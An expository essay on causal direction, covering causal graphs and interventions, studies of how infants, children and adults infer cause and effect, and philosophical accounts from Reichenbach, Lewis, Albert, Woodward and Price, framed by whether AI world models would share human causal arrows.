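# Whether learned world models encode the same causal direction humans use

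## What is a causal direction, and how do people judge it?

Causal direction refers to which of two related things is the cause and which is the effect. Rain and wet pavement are each good evidence of the other, but rain wets the pavement, and hosing down the pavement does not make it rain. People rely on this difference whenever they repair a machine, assign blame or make a plan, and they nearly always judge that the cause came before the effect.

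Philosophers since David Hume, in the eighteenth century, have argued over where the difference between cause and effect comes from, and statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when one can recover it from data. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems learn world models. A world model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict how its surroundings behave, including under its own actions. Engineers rarely write causes and effects into such a model by hand. The system learns from text, video or its own trial and error, and it may not learn the causes and effects a person would name.

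Two proposals for keeping AI safe depend on causal direction, because to apply either, someone has to say what an action affects and what it doesn't. One is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or steering the people who correct it. The other is the impact measure, a penalty on how much an AI's action changes the world compared with a baseline, such as the AI doing nothing.

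### Variables, graphs and interventions

A variable is a feature of the world that can take different values, such as a temperature or the position of a switch. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. *A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) introduces these graphs with an everyday example. Suppose you sleep badly on evenings when you drink wine. Parties might lead you to drink, and the wine might keep you awake, which gives the chain parties → wine → insomnia. Or parties might lead you to drink and the excitement of the party might separately keep you awake, which gives wine ← parties → insomnia. In this second graph, parties are a common cause, a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlated. Wine predicts insomnia under both graphs, but giving up wine would help you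 sleep only if the chain is correct.

Giving up wine is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. To represent an intervention in a causal graph, one deletes every arrow that points into the variable, fixes its value, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named this step "graph surgery". *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) explains the usual notation, in which p(y|x) is the probability of y when one observes x, and p(y|do(x)) is its probability when one brings x about. The paper counts any framework that distinguishes the two as causal.

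Not every action counts as an intervention. Gopnik and colleagues imagine someone testing whether wine keeps them awake. In one case, a worried spouse has secretly refilled half the bottles with a non-alcoholic grape drink, so deciding to drink wine no longer determines whether the person drinks any. In another, the drinker is so nervous about the experiment that the nerves alone prevent sleep. The decision then does determine whether the person drinks wine, but it also affects sleep through the nerves, so the drinker would wrongly blame the wine.

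An arrow from X to Y means that, for at least one way of holding every other variable in the graph fixed, intervening to change X changes the probability of Y. This is a claim about what an experiment would show, and it can be true even if nobody runs the experiment.

### What observation leaves open

Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each either on or off. Over a long run of observations, both are on 45 percent of the time, only X is on 5 percent, only Y is on 5 percent, and neither is on 45 percent. Each variable is therefore on half the time, and when one is on, the other is on with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

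The graph X → Y fits these figures if X is on half the time and Y matches it with probability 0.9. Both are then on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the other three figures follow in the same way. The graph Y → X fits equally well if Y is on half the time and X matches it with probability 0.9. More observations of the same kind will not show which graph is right, because they only give more precise estimates of four probabilities that are the same under both graphs.

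Now suppose someone intervenes to switch Y on. If the arrow runs from X to Y, the intervention removes it, and X is still on with probability 0.5. If the arrow runs from Y to X, it remains, and X is on with probability 0.9. X and Y could also have a hidden common cause. Let Z be a fair coin that X and Y each copy independently with probability of about 0.947. This produces the same four figures, but switching either variable does not affect the other.

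| Graph | X on, when one observes Y on | X on, when one switches Y on | Y on, when one switches X on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y → X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A third measured variable sometimes reveals the causal direction. Suppose a burglar and a neighbour's cat can each set off an alarm, and that each turns up on half of all nights, independently of the other (an unrealistic rate that keeps the sums easy). Before anyone hears the alarm, learning that the cat is there doesn't change the probability of a burglar. Once the alarm has sounded, that probability is 2/3. If someone then sees the cat, it falls back to 1/2, because the cat already accounts for the noise. The two causes were independent, but they become dependent given their shared effect. If each of the outer variables is correlated with the middle one, and no unmeasured variable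 lies behind the correlations, only a graph with both arrows pointing into the alarm produces this pattern, so the direction can be inferred without knowing which event came first.

Observation alone cannot distinguish some other graphs of three variables. Suppose X is on half the time, and Y matches X and Z matches Y, each with probability 0.9. The chain X → Y → Z gives all three on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the common-cause graph X ← Y → Z give the same probability. In all three graphs, X and Z are correlated but become independent once one knows Y. In general, two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unconnected variables both point into a third. Telling these three graphs apart requires an intervention. Switching Y on affects only Z in the chain, only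 X in the reversed chain, and both in the common-cause graph.

Inferring arrows from independences also requires two assumptions. Under the Markov assumption, a variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects, given its direct causes. Under faithfulness, the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, so no two influences cancel exactly. If parties made people sleepy through drink and kept them awake through excitement to exactly the same degree, parties and sleep would look unrelated, and the method would miss two real arrows. The method also takes the list of variables as given, though a different list might yield different arrows.

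### Temporal order, causal direction and order of prediction

The word "direction" can mean three things here, which are easy to confuse. Temporal order is which of two events happens first. Causal direction is which of two related variables changes when something intervenes on the other. The order of prediction is which variable a model is given and which it predicts.

Causal direction can differ from both temporal order and order of prediction. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, and a forecaster predicts the storm from the needle. But forcing the needle down doesn't produce a storm, because falling air pressure causes both the storm and the needle's usual drop.

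Recorded times can also give the wrong order of events. Kleinberg points out in *An Introduction to Time and Causality* that continuous glucose monitors measure the fluid between cells, which lags the blood by roughly 5 to 15 minutes. A patient's record can therefore show a rise in glucose after a meal and an insulin injection when it actually came earlier, and an analyst who trusted the timestamps might conclude that insulin raises glucose.

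The order of prediction is the weakest guide to causal direction. A model can store how often X is on and how Y depends on X, or how often Y is on and how X depends on Y. In the example above, both come to 0.5 × 0.9 and both reproduce the data perfectly, so good prediction is weak evidence of which causal direction a system encodes. A system that reads text from left to right will read "the vase broke" before "because the cat knocked it off the shelf", and will predict the cause from the effect. In a classification task, a model predicts the category from the data, but Lange and Kording note that machine-learning researchers have no settled view on whether the category causes the data or the data cause the category.

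### How people decide which way the arrow points

People judge causal direction mainly from temporal order, the results of their own and others' actions, knowledge of how things work, and covariation (how often things occur together), rather than from independence tables.

Infants show some sensitivity to causal direction in their first year. In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film of a red brick sliding into a green brick, which immediately moved away. Other infants saw a film with a half-second delay between the two movements, which breaks the causal link for adults. The experimenters showed each infant the same film until the infant lost interest, then played it backwards. Reversal changes the direction of movement in both films, but it changes which brick pushes the other only in the collision film. Baillargeon reports in *Infants' understanding of the physical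 world* that the infants looked reliably longer at the reversed collision than at the reversed delay film. She takes this and the control results to mean that infants of this age are sensitive to the causal properties of events.

The lecture notes *Detecting Launching* are more cautious, accepting that infants tell the two kinds of film apart but denying that this gives strong reason to think they perceive causation. That caution seems right, and in any case the experiment doesn't show whether infants expect causes to come first. *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023) reports that children grasp this principle in their second year.

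By adulthood, order in time is a very strong cue. In *Time in Causal Structure Learning* (2018), Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues removed covariation and showed people clips of devices whose parts lit up one after another. They reasoned that in a chain, where A causes B and B causes E, the parts can only activate in the order A, B, E. In a fork, where A causes both B and E, B can activate before E, after it, or at the same time. Someone who sees A, B, E should therefore favour the chain over the fork by three to one, and by nine to one after a second identical clip. People's judgements fitted a model that used this kind of calculation and also favoured structures with similar delays between causes and effects. People could still tell a chain from a fork when the order was always the same and only the variability of the intervals differed.

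When the timing of events conflicts with other evidence about causal direction, people often follow the timing. Bramley and colleagues describe an experiment, published by David Lagnado and Steven Sloman in 2006, in which participants repeatedly watched a virus spread through a small computer network and had to work out which machines connected to which. The virus could take a while to show, so a computer might display its infection later than a machine it had infected. People preferred networks that matched the order in which infections appeared, even where the covariation indicated the opposite direction. Kleinberg notes that these errors can persist even when participants know that the order they see may differ from the order in which things happened. Benjamin Rottman and Frank Keil ran seven experiments on systems measured at successive moments, such as an amoeba that sometimes produces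 two hormones. If something outside the system set off one hormone, and the other had changed since the previous measurement, people inferred that the first caused the second, even when the cover story said that each measurement came from a new amoeba, which makes the comparison with the previous one meaningless. *The order of things* (2014) reports that order can also outweigh the outcomes of interventions, and that people are reluctant to infer a causal link in either direction between events that seem simultaneous.

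Causal beliefs also affect the order in which people perceive events. In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed people a collision sequence with three objects in which one object started to move before its presumed cause. Viewers reported the order that made causal sense. When later offered a choice of clips, they picked one in which the cause came first instead of the one they had seen. *Causality Influences Children's and Adults' Experience of Temporal Order* finds reordering in children too. When researchers ask people what came first, the answers may therefore reflect what people believe caused what.

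Acting on a system helps people judge its causal structure. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) describes four studies in which people saw probabilistic data from a causal chain, and some could intervene while others only watched. Those who intervened chose the correct model more often, and two of the studies ruled out the explanation that they had received better information. *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007) reports evidence that preschoolers can use the results of interventions to distinguish chains from common causes, without relying on timing or knowledge of how the device works. The children could also predict the results of an intervention from a known structure.

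The best-known evidence on covariation comes from the "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. An experimenter secretly controls the box. Gopnik and colleagues gave three- and four-year-olds two tasks in which the music played all three times block A was on the box and two of the three times block B was. In one task, B failed on its own and succeeded only alongside A. In the other, B worked alone in two of three tries. Children called B a blicket 41 percent of the time in the first task and 81.5 percent in the second, though the raw frequencies were the same. They called A a blicket 96 and 97 percent of the time. Other children were asked to stop the music while both blocks were on the machine. If only A had worked before, 75 percent removed only A; if both had worked, half removed both. These children had never seen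 removing a block stop the music, so they were applying what they had learned to a new action.

This is partly graph reasoning, but in the first tasks the experimenter had told the children that blickets make the machine go. They already knew the direction, from block to box, and only had to find out which block was a cause. The same researchers also report that children can work out which of two simultaneous events caused the other. That is a purer test of direction, though the result is in some tension with the reluctance about simultaneous events in the studies above.

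Adults, at least, can rely on their knowledge of a mechanism over timing when they judge what caused an effect. Kleinberg cites experiments by Anne Schlottmann in which participants fully understood a device and knew that the real cause worked slowly. Children still blamed whatever had happened just before the effect, while adults reasoned that this later event had not had time to act. When people cannot see the mechanism, even adults find a cause less plausible the longer the delay. Young children can also revise their prior assumptions. *Conditional probability versus spatial contiguity in causal learning* (Kushnir and Gopnik, 2007) reports that preschoolers overcame their assumption that a cause must touch its effect when the contingencies contradicted it.

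*Beyond covariation* (Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues, 2007) proposes that people first guess a causal structure from temporal order, intervention and prior knowledge, and only then use statistics to confirm or reject it. This would explain why people use covariation well when the causal direction is already settled, but rely on temporal order over covariation when it is not. It would also mean that the causal directions people infer depend partly on the order in which evidence arrives.

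### Three tests of "the same direction as humans"

The claim that a system has the same causal direction as people could mean at least three things, and it might be true of a system in one sense but not in another.

The strictest test is whether the system divides the world into the same variables people use and connects them with the same arrows. It is also the hardest to run, because researchers have to find the variables and arrows inside both the system and people.

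The system and a person **give the same answers about interventions** if they agree on what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. *Causal inference*, a textbook chapter, describes a suitable test by Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer. People learn that two hormones in chimpanzees, sonin and xanthan, rise and fall together, either because one drives the other or because something else drives both. They are then asked what level of xanthan to expect when they see high sonin, and what level to expect when someone raises sonin artificially. Only the second question distinguishes the two structures. If a system and a person use the same variables and agree on every possible intervention, they must also agree on the arrows, because arrows are defined by the effects of interventions. If their variables differ, or they are asked only a few questions, they can give the same answers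 even though their causal graphs differ.

A system makes the **same judgements** as people if it gives the same answers they do when asked what caused what, including their mistakes. A system that worked out the true connections in the virus experiment would not meet this criterion, because most people get them wrong.

The last two tests can give different results even within one person. In *Temporal information and children's and adults' causal inferences*, McCormack and Burns showed participants an event A followed by B and C, which occurred either together or in sequence. The timing changed what adults and six- to seven-year-olds said about the causal structure. It also changed the adults' predictions about interventions, but not the children's, and the children's predictions did not reliably agree with their judgements of structure. Timing did not change four-year-olds' causal judgements,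 so anyone who applies the test of same judgements has to say which humans they mean.

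## Does the physical world supply a causal direction?

People and AI systems learn about the same physical world. If that world determines which of two events is the cause, a system that learns about it well enough should arrive at the causal directions people use without being taught them. If it doesn't, two systems could both be right about the physics and still disagree about which event causes the other.

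### The laws of motion have no arrow

Bertrand Russell argued in "On the Notion of Cause", a 1912 address reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, that advanced physics has no use for causes. One of his examples was gravity. If you know where the planets are and how they are moving at one moment, Newton's equations let you calculate where they will be in a century or where they were a century ago. The future therefore determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future. A film of the planets played backwards would show motions that obey the same laws.

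Ismael, in *Causation in a Physical World*, describes the best-known reply, by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so bad breath predicts cancer, but treating bad breath does not prevent cancer. Someone who knew only which states of the world occur together could not tell which treatments would work. So people need causal directions, and if the laws do not supply them, they must come from something else.

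Price and Weslake argue in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation* that defining the cause as whichever event comes first, as Hume did, doesn't explain the practical difference between past and future. For example, nothing you do now will make your ticket more likely to have won yesterday's lottery, and the definition doesn't explain why. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, adds that people often work out causal direction without knowing the order of events.

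Many everyday processes run only one way, even though the laws governing their particles allow both directions. Milk mixes into coffee and never unmixes. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to an observer, and it is higher for mixed milk than for a separate drop. The rise of entropy from an ordered past to a disordered future is called the thermodynamic gradient. Several philosophers have tried to derive causal direction from this gradient, or from statistical patterns related to it.

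### Reichenbach's forks

Hans Reichenbach made an early and detailed attempt in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. He started from improbable coincidences. In an example that Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes, both lamps in a room go out suddenly, and people look for a burned-out fuse because two bulbs are unlikely to fail together by chance. Reichenbach's common cause principle generalises this. If A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause, C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives four conditions that C has to meet:

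1. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
2. P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
3. P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions mean that A and B are independent once we know whether C occurred. Reichenbach describes this by saying that C "screens off" A from B. The other two mean that A and B are each more likely when C occurs. Three events that meet all four conditions form a conjunctive fork.

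One of Reichenbach's examples concerns two actors who usually eat together. Let C be a bad meal, and let A and B be the two actors falling ill. Suppose that C has probability 0.5, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after a bad meal and 0.2 after a good one. Each is then ill half the time. Both are ill with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the illnesses were independent. Learning that one actor is ill therefore raises the probability that the other is ill from 0.5 to 0.68. But the illnesses are no longer correlated once you know whether the meal was bad, because the second actor's probability of illness is then 0.8 after a bad meal and 0.2 after a good one, whether or not the first actor is ill.

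A little algebra shows that the four conditions always produce a correlation:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is the gap between 0.34 and 0.25. Conditions 3 and 4 make both brackets positive, so the gap is positive as long as C is neither certain nor impossible.

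None of the four conditions refers to time, so a later event could in principle meet them. Suppose the theatre cancels the show whenever either actor is ill, which happens with probability 0.66. Among cancelled shows, each actor is ill 76 percent of the time, so if the illnesses were independent given a cancellation, both actors would be ill 57 percent of the time. The true figure is 52 percent, so the cancellation, a joint effect of the illnesses, does not screen them off from each other. Reichenbach called a fork "open to the future" if only an earlier event screens off the correlation, and "open to the past" if only a later event does. He claimed that the world contains many forks open to the future and few or none open to the past, and he proposed that this asymmetry gives causation its direction.

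Reichenbach saw the asymmetry as a counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system can rise but not fall. The entropy of the two actors' illnesses is −Σ p log p, summed over the four combinations of ill and well. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34, it is about 1.90 bits. If the illnesses were independent, it would be 2 bits, the maximum when each actor is ill half the time. Finding a correlation is therefore like finding a system in a state of low entropy. If you find an ice cube in a warm drink, you infer that someone put it there recently, and he thought that a correlation similarly points to an earlier interaction. The analogy is imperfect because, as Paul Horwich objected, people also infer a past bombing from a pile of rubble, which has higher entropy than the buildings did.

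### Where the forks fail

A more basic problem with the fork is that chains produce the same independences as common causes, so screening off does not show which way the arrows point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Reichenbach should have looked instead for independent causes with a shared effect, like the burglar and the cat.

Frank Arntzenius raised another problem, which arises if the laws are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. The bad meal corresponds to a large set of possible microscopic states. Following each of those states forward to next week gives a second set, and the world will be in that set next week exactly when the meal was bad. Being in the second set is therefore a later event that screens off the two illnesses just as well as the meal does, and the same construction works for any fork.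 It seems reasonable to reply that the second set is not a proper event, because it is a scattered collection of states with nothing else in common, but then Reichenbach's asymmetry exists only relative to a choice of which sets of states count as events.

Even if only macroscopic events are allowed, the kind people can observe, a fork can be open to the past. Arntzenius gives an example in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*. Cleopatra puts a single molecule of deadly poison into each of a hundred goblets of wine and makes a hundred slaves drink half a goblet each. Those who swallow the molecule develop a red left hand and a red right hand, and then die. The earlier event that screens off the two red hands is the molecule's being in the half that the slave drank, which is microscopic. The only macroscopic event that screens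 them off is the death, which comes afterwards, so this fork is open to the past.

The principle also fails if one allows only microscopic variables. Two particles in a singlet state always give opposite results when someone measures their spins in the same direction. Their earlier quantum state doesn't determine which particle will give which result, so it cannot screen off the correlation. Physicists have shown that no hidden earlier cause could screen it off either, provided that the choice of measurement on one particle doesn't affect the other and that the hidden cause is independent of both choices.

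Other exceptions are less exotic. Venetian sea levels and British bread prices have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated over time, though presumably neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Birds in a flock may turn together because each stays close to its neighbours, without a leader or any single earlier event that explains why their movements match.

Whether a common cause screens off its effects from each other depends on how those effects are described. Suppose that, once the common cause C is known, A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Now replace them with their sum, D = A + B, and their difference, E = A − B. If D is 2 or −2, E must be 0, and if D is 0, E must be 2 or −2. D and E are therefore dependent even when C is known, so C does not screen off D and E from each other. Each pair can be defined from the other, since A =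 (D + E)/2 and B = (D − E)/2, so the fact that D and E were defined from A and B is no reason to call them artificial.

Arntzenius answers that A and B usually describe things in separate places, such as two actors' bodies. Once two processes have separated, the microscopic influences on one are independent of those on the other, because the early universe was microscopically disordered. This explains why the principle works so often. It also implies that the principle holds when each variable describes only one of the processes, but can fail when variables mix them.

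### Lewis's traces and Elga's egg

David Lewis looked for the direction of causation in counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. He held that a chain of counterfactual dependence links a cause to its effect. If you had typed different words today, there would be different words on the page tomorrow, but yesterday would have been the same. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis tried to explain this difference between past and future without assuming it.

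Lewis's method was to imagine a possible world in which the supposition is true and which otherwise resembles ours as closely as possible. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the button that launches nuclear missiles. If the laws are deterministic, a world that obeys them perfectly but in which he presses the button must differ from ours at every moment, back to the remote past. Lewis instead allowed a small "miracle", a local violation of our laws, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain and leading him to press the button. This world has exactly our past until just before he presses it, and a very different future.

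Keeping our future and changing the past instead would take a large and varied miracle to remove every trace of the button-pressing, including the fingerprint, the click on the tape, Nixon's memories, the slight warmth in the wire and the light that has already left through the window. When comparing worlds, Lewis gave first priority to avoiding large miracles and second priority to matching our world exactly over as large a region as possible, so the closest world is one that keeps the past and changes the future.

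Lewis thought the difference arose because events leave so many traces. Given the laws of nature, many separate combinations of later traces would each guarantee that an event happened, whereas an event rarely has more than one or two sufficient sets of earlier conditions. He called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. He admitted at the end of the paper that he did not know how to connect it with entropy.

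Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, showed that the connection undermines the argument. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. If you reversed the velocity of every particle at 8:05, the egg would uncook, and vibrations would converge on the pan and throw the egg back up into its shell. This requires extremely precise coordination among the particles. If you also shifted a few molecules in the pan, they would knock their neighbours off course, the disruption would spread, and the egg would stay in the pan.

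Running the laws backwards from 8:05 is just as sensitive to small changes. If the positions of a few molecules at that moment were different, the laws would give a past in which Gretta never cracked the egg. Instead, it formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime and gradually un-rotted. After 8:05 this world is exactly like ours, and it took only a small miracle to produce. Gretta still remembers cracking the egg, and her neighbour's videotape still shows her doing it, but both are wrong. So the traces do not guarantee the event, even in combination with the laws, and Lewis's asymmetry fails as he stated it. Restoring it requires a reason to rule out pasts like this one.

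### Albert and Loewer's ordered beginning

Ludwig Boltzmann explained the rise of entropy by counting microscopic states. If a system is not yet in equilibrium, far more of the states it could be in lead to higher entropy than to lower. Josef Loschmidt pointed out that the same count applies backwards in time. By itself, it implies that entropy was probably higher in the past too, so a half-melted ice cube was probably once all liquid water. To avoid this conclusion, physicists have to add an assumption about how things began.

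The philosopher David Albert uses the term "past hypothesis" for the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. In *Time and Chance* (2000), he combined it with the laws of motion and a statistical postulate, which assigns probabilities to the microscopic states compatible with what one can observe. Barry Loewer used the same combination to give an account of counterfactuals.

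Comparing two sets of possible histories shows how a causal direction emerges. Both sets fit the present scene and start from the same ordered beginning, but in one you strike a match in the next moment, and in the other you don't. The futures soon differ visibly, since one contains a flame, while the visible pasts are nearly the same. Loewer pictures the histories as a tree with a single trunk that branches towards the future. Gretta's rotten egg is not on the tree, because its history does not run back to that ordered beginning.

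Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, extends this to causal graphs. He combines Loewer's counterfactuals with a test based on interventions, and argues that one can reconstruct a graph whose arrows run from past to future and never form a loop. He also argues that this justifies the Markov assumption, which methods for inferring causes from data usually take for granted. The direction still depends on an assumption. Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, describes Albert's asymmetry as the result of holding the past hypothesis fixed when judging a counterfactual. But unlike Hume's definition, the past hypothesis is a claim about the universe, and thermodynamics provides evidence for it.

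Mathias Frisch objects that the structure is sometimes more like a web than a tree. Suppose a gas starts in either the left or the right half of a container and then spreads through both. Afterwards, a microscopic state that came from the left may differ only by a tiny local change from one that came from the right. On Albert's account, then, a tiny change now would go with a large difference in the past. This looks like a real exception, but nobody could use it, because nobody could tell which change goes with which starting point.

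Price and Weslake also object that the universe's low-entropy beginning cannot explain why trying to affect yesterday seems absurd. If we learned that the universe must also end with very low entropy, billions of years from now, we would presumably still think that we could affect tomorrow, and they argue that the same reasoning applies to the past. They look for the explanation in the situation of the deliberating agent instead. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain deliberation, but much weaker against the claim that matters for a learner, that observable processes differ systematically between the two directions of time.

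### Woodward's flagpole

James Woodward approaches causal direction without relying on timing or entropy. Given any two of a flagpole's height, the sun's angle and the length of the pole's shadow, you can calculate the third. Yet people use the height and angle to explain the shadow, not the shadow and angle to explain the height. The philosopher Carl Hempel treated this preference as a matter of psychology.

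Woodward argues that causal direction reflects a pattern in the world. Suppose, for example, that a town has equal numbers of 5-metre and 10-metre poles. You look at a randomly chosen pole either when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, which makes the shadow as long as the pole, or when it is at about 27 degrees, which makes the shadow twice as long. The four combinations of pole height and sun angle are equally likely.

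| Height of pole | Angle of sun | Length of shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 45° | 5 m |
| 5 m | 27° | 10 m |
| 10 m | 45° | 10 m |
| 10 m | 27° | 20 m |

The pole's height is independent of the sun's angle. But a 20-metre shadow is evidence of both a tall pole and a low sun, so the shadow's length is statistically dependent on both. If the angle and the shadow were separate causes of the height, we would expect them to be independent of each other, and they are not. Of the two proposals, only the one with arrows from height and angle to shadow fits. The sun's daily movement is also close to an experiment, since it changes the shadow without changing the pole's height.

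The argument needs some causal assumptions, namely that no hidden common cause lies behind the three variables and that causally unconnected variables are statistically independent. Woodward (2022), in *Responses*, accepts this and cites Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". He was replying to Katrina Elliott and Marc Lange, who imagine someone blowing up flagpoles over the course of a day so that height and angle become correlated. They point out that the pole would still cause the shadow. Woodward answers that if height and angle are dependent, one has to find the direction by some other means. So independence is evidence of causal direction, but a causal direction can exist without it.

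Woodward also doubts that causal direction belongs only to large-scale things. He suggests that no one doubts that when proton beams collide in a particle accelerator and scatter, the collision causes the scattering. Price and Weslake think that a causal direction based on large-scale statistics probably does not extend to individual particles. The accelerator example doesn't resolve the disagreement, because people prepare the beams and read the detectors, and both are large-scale processes with an obvious direction. Woodward makes a stronger point when he says that atoms and molecules can have independent starting conditions too.

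The flagpole example is connected to entropy. In our world, separate processes tend to start out independent and become correlated by interacting. Arntzenius attributes this to the same microscopic disorder that underlies thermodynamics. Woodward says that a world where entropy fell would lack the conditions for applying our causal concepts.

### What a learner should find

These accounts support a prediction about any learner, human or artificial, whose evidence comes from our part of the universe and whose variables describe large-scale things in separate places. It should find that correlations between those variables usually disappear once it conditions on something earlier, that independent influences combine to produce shared effects, and that its own actions make visible differences afterwards but not before. The causal arrows it learns should therefore run from past to future, as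 people's do.

The prediction covers only which way causal arrows point overall, not which variables they connect. For example, one cannot tell from the thermodynamic gradient alone that a falling barometer has no effect on the storm that follows. The prediction also does not apply where the data contain no gradient. A system that learned only from the positions and velocities of idealised planets could not distinguish the two directions of time, as Russell said.

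Most importantly, the prediction depends on which variables the learner uses. A system that tracked sums and differences of separate quantities could have the same data as people and predict equally well, but its variables might not have the independences that people use to tell causes from effects.

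## Does causal direction depend on the agent who acts?

Perspectivalism is the view that the difference between cause and effect depends on the situation of an agent who deliberates and acts. Its defenders accept that events follow patterns whether or not anyone is there to use them, but deny that the patterns alone determine which of two connected events is the cause. If they are right, an AI whose situation as an agent was different enough from that of people could disagree with them about causal direction without being wrong about anything.

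### From Ramsey to agent probabilities

Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in "General Propositions and Causality" (1929). He noticed that what someone does can be good evidence about the past. In *The practical arrow*, Price gives the example of a woman choosing a kind of doughnut that people who grew up in Berlin tend to like. Her choice gives an onlooker some reason to think she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. Ramsey explained this by saying that people deciding what to do treat their choice as irrelevant to the past and trace its consequences forwards. He thought that the difference between cause and effect comes from the situation of deciding, and means nothing to someone who only wants to know or classify the facts.

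According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Peter Menzies and Huw Price defined causation in 1993 by saying that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They measured effectiveness by the "agent probability" of B given A, which is the probability that B would happen if one freely chose to make A happen.

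The agent probability of a storm given a low barometer needle is no higher than on any other day, so pushing the needle down is not a means to a storm. Agent probability is close to p(y|do(x)), but Menzies and Price wanted to explain the "do" through people's experience of acting.

Menzies and Price compared causation with colour. On one common account, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light, and this doesn't imply that sunsets were colourless before anyone could see them. They argued that causes can likewise exist where nobody can act. On their view, we can say that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake because the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a model resembles the plates in the right way only if the same causal processes operate in both,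 so the account assumes the causation it is meant to explain.

Free choice is also not enough, because an experimenter could read the air pressure and freely choose to set the barometer needle to match it, and the needle would still predict storms. The choice has to be independent of the storm's other causes, which is why later writers replaced "free action" with a technical definition of intervention. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price accepts this correction but compares it to learning that a shop's lighting has misled you about the colour of a tie.

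### Price's argument from deliberation

Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, argues that the direction of causation in time also depends on the agent. The argument has roughly five steps.

1. Anyone who deliberates takes some facts to be open to choice and treats the rest as fixed.
2. Nobody can coherently treat the same fact both as information to use in a decision and as something the decision will settle. Whatever one could know before choosing is therefore fixed.
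3. Before they choose, people can know a lot about the past, because they have memories and records of it. They have nothing similar for the future. So they treat the past as fixed and some of the future as open.
4. To intervene is to settle something that was not already fixed, and an effect is something one can settle by settling something else. People's causes therefore come before their effects.
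5. An agent that could know the future but not the past before choosing would put its causes after its effects.

The creatures in the last step might live in a region of the universe where the thermodynamic gradient runs opposite to ours. They would remember what we call the future. In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) quotes Price's claims that such regions may exist, that their inhabitants would think causation runs from our future to our past, and that their view would be as valid as ours. Price thinks the possibility alone makes causal direction a matter of perspective.

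The doughnut example shows how one regularity could support both views. Suppose Berlin childhoods and adult doughnut cravings are correlated. If we raise a child in Berlin, we act before the childhood and leave later events alone, so the craving still appears. If we induce a craving in an adult, we act between the childhood and the craving, so the craving no longer indicates where the person grew up. We conclude that the childhood causes the craving. A reversed agent would act on each event from the side that is later by our clocks. Interfering with the childhood would then break its link to the craving, while interfering with the craving would leave the link intact, so the agent would conclude that the craving causes the childhood.

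Price compares "cause" with "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but people on each side of a border apply the word to those on the other, and neither side is mistaken. Ismael rejects this comparison because nobody can use "foreigner" properly without knowing that it depends on who is speaking, whereas people use "cause" perfectly well without suspecting that it depends on them. She prefers to compare it with simultaneity. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's state of motion, and nobody could have learned this by thinking about what the word means. Her comparison seems better because it lets causal claims be about the world rather than the speaker, even if their direction depends on a frame of reference that people share and rarely notice.

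### Woodward's objection

James Woodward thinks that accounts like this make causation too dependent on people. In his view, an intervention is any process with the right causal features, whether or not a person carries it out. He accepts that people choose which variables to use and how finely to describe them, but he thinks that how the variables are causally related is an objective matter "once one fixes the variables one is talking about" (quoted in Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021, *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*). He also asks why evolution would have led people to distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations.

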